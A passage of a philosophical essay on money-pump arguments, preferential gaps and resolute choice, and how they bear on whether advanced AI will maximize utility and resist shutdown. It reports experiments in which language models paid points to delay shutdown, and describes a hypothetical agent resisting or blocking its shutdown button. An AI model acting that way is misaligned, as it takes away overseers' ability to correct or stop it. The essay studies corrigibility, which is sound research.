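This rule does not help an agent with cyclic preferences. If the agent plans to keep A in the Upfront pump, it will prefer to depart from the plan at node 3, and the rule lets it take C. The agent can foresee this at node 1, so it pays.

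In the Precaution pump, however, an agent that has preferential gaps and plans to keep A never prefers to depart from its plan, because at each node it either prefers A to what is on offer or has a gap between the two. If rationality requires it to follow the plan in such cases, it declines four times and keeps A without paying.

The rule also undermines Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, the principle that makes the pump forcing. Gustafsson defended the principle by arguing that the first swap in the Single-Souring pump must be irrational because the second, from B to A⁻, is not. But if the agent planned to swap once and keep B, the second swap is irrational under the Conservative Approach, and there is no longer any reason to consider the first irrational.

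This works only if the Conservative Approach is a requirement of rationality. Gustafsson points out that an agent that merely tends to keep its plans doesn't violate separability. But such an agent isn't a counterexample to his argument, since the argument doesn't depend on what the agent will actually do later. Rabinowicz may have had the weaker idea in mind, since he stresses that it is rational for an agent to expect to keep its plans.

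Gustafsson doubts there is such a requirement. Suppose the agent has reached node 4 of the Precaution pump, where it can have A or B⁻. When it made its plan, it didn't prefer A to B⁻. Presumably its only reason not to plan for B⁻ was that it could have B instead, and B is no longer available. So it is hard to see what would be wrong with taking B⁻ now. That would make declining B at node 3 look foolish, but Gustafsson thinks any mistake would lie in that earlier choice.

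### A policy about options already turned down

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy that achieves much the same result as resolute choice without a plan. The agent keeps track of the options it has turned down, and never chooses anything if it strictly prefers one of them.

In the Single-Souring pump, an agent that has swapped A for B has turned down A. It prefers A to A⁻, so the policy rules out A⁻ and it keeps B. In the Precaution pump, if the agent declines A⁻ at node 1, it can't take A⁻⁻ at node 2, because it prefers A⁻, which it has already turned down. At node 3 it may take B or decline. If it declines, the policy rules out B⁻ at node 4, because the agent prefers B, and it keeps A. Either way, it ends up with A or B and never pays.

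Thornley also gives a proof that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference. The proof has three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- The agent can use backward induction.

Take a tree in which the agent can have A at node 1 or move on to node 2, where it can have B or C. The agent knows the tree and looks ahead, so it moves on only if at least one of B and C is not strictly worse than A by its own preferences. Suppose that at node 2 the policy makes it act against a preference. Then the policy must rule out one option, say B, because the agent prefers A to B, and leave it with C, although it prefers B to C. By transitivity, it also prefers A to C. But then it would not have moved on to node 2, so the policy cannot make it act against a preference there. According to Thornley, the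 proof extends easily to trees with more outcomes.

The transitivity assumption is essential, as the Upfront pump shows. If an agent with cyclic preferences follows the policy and declines A⁻ and B, it can't take C at node 3, because it prefers B to C. It must keep A, which protects its dollar, even though it prefers C to A. For cyclic preferences, Thornley's policy therefore becomes the Counter-Preferential Approach.

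Once the agent has given up A for B, it behaves as though it preferred B to A⁻, so the policy can seem like a way of revising one's preferences. Thornley accepts that the agent will behave as though its preferences were complete once, for every pair of options with a gap between them, it has turned down something it prefers to one of the two. He adds that this may take a very long time or never happen. In the meantime the agent still has its gaps, and would choose freely between A⁻ and B if it were offered them without having turned down A.

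In an online exchange with Thornley, Gustafsson replied that the policy is the same as the Conservative Approach, which his book had already addressed. He argued that at the second node of the Single-Souring pump, the agent has no reason to rule out A⁻. The agent could have had A earlier, but this shouldn't concern it now, and its only other remaining option, B, is not better than A⁻. He also argued that the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, because an agent with complete preferences can avoid the same pumps. Thornley was willing to grant the point about reasons because his claim was about how advanced AI systems will behave, not what rationality requires.

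Gustafsson's point about complete preferences is correct, but it supports his argument that gaps are irrational because they force an agent to pay less than it may seem to. If an agent can keep its gaps, go against none of its preferences and still never pay, it has no reason to close them just because that would also have kept it from paying. It may have good reason to keep them, for instance if it would otherwise have to invent a ranking between things it can't compare.

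The point about reasons is more damaging. Anyone who defends gaps as rational in this way has to explain what would be wrong with taking A⁻ at the second node, when the agent doesn't prefer B and can no longer get A. The policy's overall usefulness isn't enough, because Gustafsson can accept it and still deny that it bears on the choice at that node. But he also needs a defence of separability that doesn't assume that closed options are irrelevant. His appeal to sunk costs is weakest here, because an agent that remembers what it turned down gives up nothing it prefers.

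## What the dispute means for the claim that advanced AI will maximize utility

Thornley proposed his policy in reply to people working on AI safety who predict that a sufficiently advanced AI system will act as an expected-utility maximizer. The usual case for this prediction is known as the coherence argument and seems to go back to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro on self-improving AI:

1. An agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. These are strategies that are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none.
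2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as expected-utility maximizers.

People who use the argument typically then infer that such systems would try to acquire resources and resist being shut down, since both help with many different goals.

Some people who argue that advanced AI will maximize utility cite "coherence theorems" in support of the first premise. In 2023 Thornley reviewed these theorems and argued that none of them establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent maximizes expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy the four axioms, but this implies nothing about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The Complete Class Theorem comes closest because it links undominated policies to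 expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining support comes from money-pump arguments, which rely on assumptions that one can reject.

### Requirements and predictions

Even if Gustafsson is right that rationality requires complete preferences, the prediction that advanced AI will maximize utility follows only if advanced AI systems will be rational in his sense. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that it matters little whether resolute agents are irrational, so long as resolute choice is possible, which he considers undeniable. He argues that if people can train artificial agents to make plans and stick to them, money pumps give those agents no reason to complete their preferences.

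In their online exchange, Gustafsson said he saw no reason why consequentialism, which implies Decision-Tree Separability, would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. This is a fair point about norms, since a principle that binds people presumably binds machines too. But a machine can violate a norm that applies to it, and Gustafsson also remarked that lots of people may be irrational.

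Even if rationality requires maximizing utility, predicting that advanced AI will do so takes a reason to expect that violators will change or that training will remove them. The obvious reason is that violators lose things they value. This works fairly well for cyclic preferences, because an agent that looks ahead in the Upfront pump must either pay or pass up something it prefers. It works badly for preferential gaps, because an agent that never takes anything worse than an option it has turned down loses nothing by ignoring separability. Preventing losses therefore gives nobody a reason to train the habit out of it.

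*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that rational agents need not maximize expected utility, and that designers could instead build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally coherent but fit no overall utility function.

### What is left without Completeness

Giving up Completeness also weakens the case for other axioms, because several later arguments in Gustafsson's book rely on it. Suppose an agent violates Transitivity, so that X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z but not X ≿ Z. Given Completeness, the agent must prefer Z to X, and a trader can use that preference to lead it through a cycle of trades. Without Completeness, the agent may instead have a preferential gap between X and Z.

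The book's argument for Acyclicity, which rules out cycles of strict preference such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, doesn't need Completeness, because the cycle already contains every preference the trader uses. Completeness is also unnecessary in the argument for a weak form of Independence, which forbids an agent that prefers X to Y from preferring a lottery with Y to the same lottery with X in place of Y. The strong form requires the agent to prefer the lottery with X, so an argument for it also has to exclude a preferential gap between the two lotteries. Continuity raises a similar problem, since an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z may have a gap between Y and every lottery that mixes X and Z.

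An agent that satisfies only Acyclicity and weak Independence still has fairly orderly preferences, but they may not fit any utility function. Suppose it prefers A to A⁻ but has a preferential gap between A and B and another between A⁻ and B. If a gap meant equal utility, A and A⁻ would both have the same utility as B, and so the same utility as each other, which contradicts the agent's preference for A.

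### Whether an agent would close its own gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell defend the coherence argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have a veto. In their example, David and John share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
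| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can miss a chance to trade from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. Their joint preferences would then be complete, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

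If one swap comes up more often than the other, this contract may leave one of them worse off. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let chance decide whether each man gives up his veto. Anchovy becomes more common as John's probability of giving up his veto rises, and less common as David's rises, so some pair of probabilities leaves its frequency unchanged. With those probabilities, the contract's only effect is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. The same method can be used whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps will tend to commit themselves in ways that complete their preferences.

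Thornley replied in the comments that the contract helps only because the committee's veto rule is short-sighted. He proposed a different rule, the Caprice Rule, which forbids a series of trades if another available series leads to a result that all the agent's utility functions rank at least as high and at least one ranks higher. The rule entails his policy about options already turned down and also covers options still to come. If David and John know they can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, the rule forbids them to keep the mushroom pizza. They may end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and they still have no joint preference between those.

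Thornley adds that an agent that does not look ahead will not know what it has missed, so missing it gives the agent no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth objected that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley answers by treating the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose there is an even chance that someone will offer pepperoni for anchovy. If David and John take the anchovy and plan to swap it when they can, David's expected utility is 2.5 and John's is 2, compared with 1 for David and 2 for John if they keep the mushroom. The Caprice Rule therefore forbids keeping the mushroom. If the chance were lower, John would do worse on average by trading, and the rule would allow either choice.

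A related objection is that the rule completes an agent's preferences gradually, and that when many trades are possible the agent must complete them in advance or risk a dominated strategy. Thornley replies that chance may leave an agent with something worse than it would have got by choosing differently, but that this happens to agents with complete preferences too. The reply seems right, because ending up worse off by chance doesn't mean that the agent's strategy was dominated.

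The argument is stronger if someone other than the agent does the looking ahead. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or the training process could settle the preferences of an agent that then trades short-sightedly. Thornley grants that this might produce complete preferences, and that standard training might make it hard to avoid. But he points out that completing them helps only if some trades are likelier than others. Suppose a short-sighted agent has a gap between A and B, and A⁺ and B⁺ are slightly better versions of each. It will face one of two situations with equal probability. In one, choosing B would later let it get A⁺, and in the other, choosing A would later let it get B⁺. If it chooses A with probability *p*, its chance of missing an improvement is

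0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5,

whatever *p* is. So giving it a preference between A and B would not help. But real environments are rarely so evenly balanced, so this reply limits the argument without defeating it.

Thornley also admits that an agent following the Caprice Rule would be indifferent to completing its preferences, since doing so wouldn't lead it to act against its current preferences. The gaps in its preferences might therefore disappear for reasons unrelated to money pumps.

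### A rule that avoids dominated plans

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a more general defence of gaps. Under Petersen's choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent first excludes every plan it likes less than another available plan, and any plan it considers exactly as good as an excluded one. It may then pick any remaining plan that is not worse than an alternative it had earlier. The rule therefore excludes A⁻ in the Single-Souring pump, as Thornley's policy does.

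Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, even if every other step is indifference. Some of the proofs also assume that the preferences stay the same. Given these assumptions, an agent that follows the rule never ends up with a dominated plan and never has to choose against a preference. If the agent knows how its choices will turn out, this holds for both naive and sophisticated choice. Under uncertainty, it still holds for sophisticated choice, but for naive choice it also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

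Petersen's rule takes account of options that are no longer available, so Gustafsson would reject it and Thornley's policy for the same reason. But the coherence argument's first premise is a general claim, and an agent that follows Petersen's rule is a counterexample to it.

Petersen then asks whether repeated choices would remove the gaps, so that the agent came to act as though its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that they would not if the agent knew the decision tree or could assign probabilities to the ways the tree might continue. For example, suppose a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water sets off towards the hay. Anyone can then predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose the water.

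The result can change if the tree turns out to have branches the agent had never considered. If these contain no new outcomes, its choices remain as free as before. If they do, the agent may end up choosing as if it had a preference between some outcomes it cannot compare, but Petersen proves that this effect is limited. If outcomes are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but none from different classes, it always remains free to choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes, however many choices it faces. For example, a shopper who can rank apples against apples and oranges against oranges, but never an apple against an orange, would always remain free to choose between the best apple and the best orange. The proof assumes that preference and comparability are both transitive and that the tree contains no chance events.

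In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the rule only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that an agent that picks B from A, A⁺ and B might pick A⁺ the next time it has the same choice, so its first pick does not reveal a preference.

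That is a good answer to the claim that the agent must really be a utility maximizer. For safety, though, Wentworth's worry remains, because an agent could arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen agreed that the rule alone does not prevent this and that Thornley's proposal needs its further conditions.

### Gaps as a way to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown

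Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. An agent with complete preferences will rarely be exactly indifferent between an early shutdown and a late one, and even if it is, a small improvement to either gives it a reason to interfere. If the agent has a preferential gap between them instead, a small improvement to one need not make the agent prefer it. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they shut down at the same time. He argues that, with some further conditions, such an agent will never give up anything it values to change the probability of being shut down at a particular time. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips has one and can give it up to resist shutdown, which raises its chance of surviving to make two more from 10% to 90%. Resisting raises the expected total from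 1.2 paperclips to 1.8, so an agent that maximizes paperclips resists. Thornley's agent doesn't, because for each possible shutdown time it would have one paperclip fewer. The plan fails if the agent closes its gaps to protect itself from money pumps, so it matters to Thornley that resolute choice lets an agent avoid money pumps while keeping its gaps.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a training method for this. An agent faces the same task repeatedly without being able to see its earlier choices, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same shutdown time. On its *i*-th attempt, the reward is

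λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × (*c*/*m*),

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen that shutdown time, *k* is the number of available times, *c* is its score and *m* is the best possible score for that time. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two times and the agent has chosen the early one twice. A perfect score on the third attempt then earns 0.9 for the early time and about 1.11 for the late one. The best strategy is to choose between the times at random and do the task as well as possible either way.

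In April the team reported that a language model chose between shutdown times almost perfectly at random, but they later found that the order of the options partly explained their language-model results. For the October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, they retrained four larger models with the options in random order. These models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on new tasks, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same shutdown time and 1 means an even split. Models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06.

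The update also includes a harder test of whether the models would pay to delay shutdown. In one example, paying costs two points at either shutdown time but raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50. A second version of the test offers only small gains. The percentages of answers that paid were:

| Model | Ordinary reward | New reward | Ordinary reward, small gain | New reward, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
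| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

The training made every model less likely to accept a lower score in order to change the shutdown odds, although it never included choices of this kind. The models still changed the odds at least 94% of the time when this improved their score at one shutdown time and lowered it at neither, so the training didn't just make them more erratic. But an agent with the preferences Thornley wants would never accept a lower score to change the odds, and all four models still did so about two-thirds of the time or more on the main test.

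In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. The retrained models scored at least 0.99 out of 1 for usefulness, but this doesn't answer Thorstad's argument, because usefulness was measured only against the best possible score for the chosen shutdown time. A model that stops early and scores 3 can count as fully useful even if it could have scored 9 by continuing. The team plans to test usefulness in the ordinary sense later.

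Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, would instead give up Continuity. They would give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the agent's task, so that no gain on the task could outweigh them.

### What language models' choices reveal

Researchers have also begun to measure how far the choices of existing language models fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models choose between pairs of outcomes. They fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome a utility with some random variation, and checked how well it predicted the choices. Its predictions were more accurate for larger language models. These were also less often indifferent, which the researchers interpret as a form of emerging completeness.

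*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) covers seven more recent models and four subjects: religion, animals, countries and policy. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that were not used to fit them, and they predicted at least 88.9% for every model and subject. The choices also passed checks for transitivity. However, the study reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behave.

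In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) test whether models' trade-offs between moral values are transitive. They reason that no process that ranks the values could produce intransitive choices, and add that a utility function also requires Completeness.

These results are some evidence against widespread cycles in the models' choices, at least on the subjects tested. They are much weaker evidence for Completeness. A model that has to pick one of two outcomes will pick one even if it has a preferential gap between them, and it may pick the same one every time without preferring it. Testing for gaps would require repeating the choices with one outcome made slightly worse.

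Separate pairwise choices also can't show how a model would choose over a sequence. Myopic, sophisticated and resolute agents with the same preferences would give the same answers, because they differ only when earlier or later choices matter. The Single-Souring pump suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers could offer a model that has A the chance to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A⁻. They could compare its second choice with how it chooses between A⁻ and B when it has never had A. If it often takes A⁻ when it has never had A, but hardly ever after giving up A, it is choosing as Thornley's policy requires. If it takes A⁻ equally often in both situations, its choices fit Decision-Tree Separability, and it will sometimes end up with A⁻ when it could have kept A.
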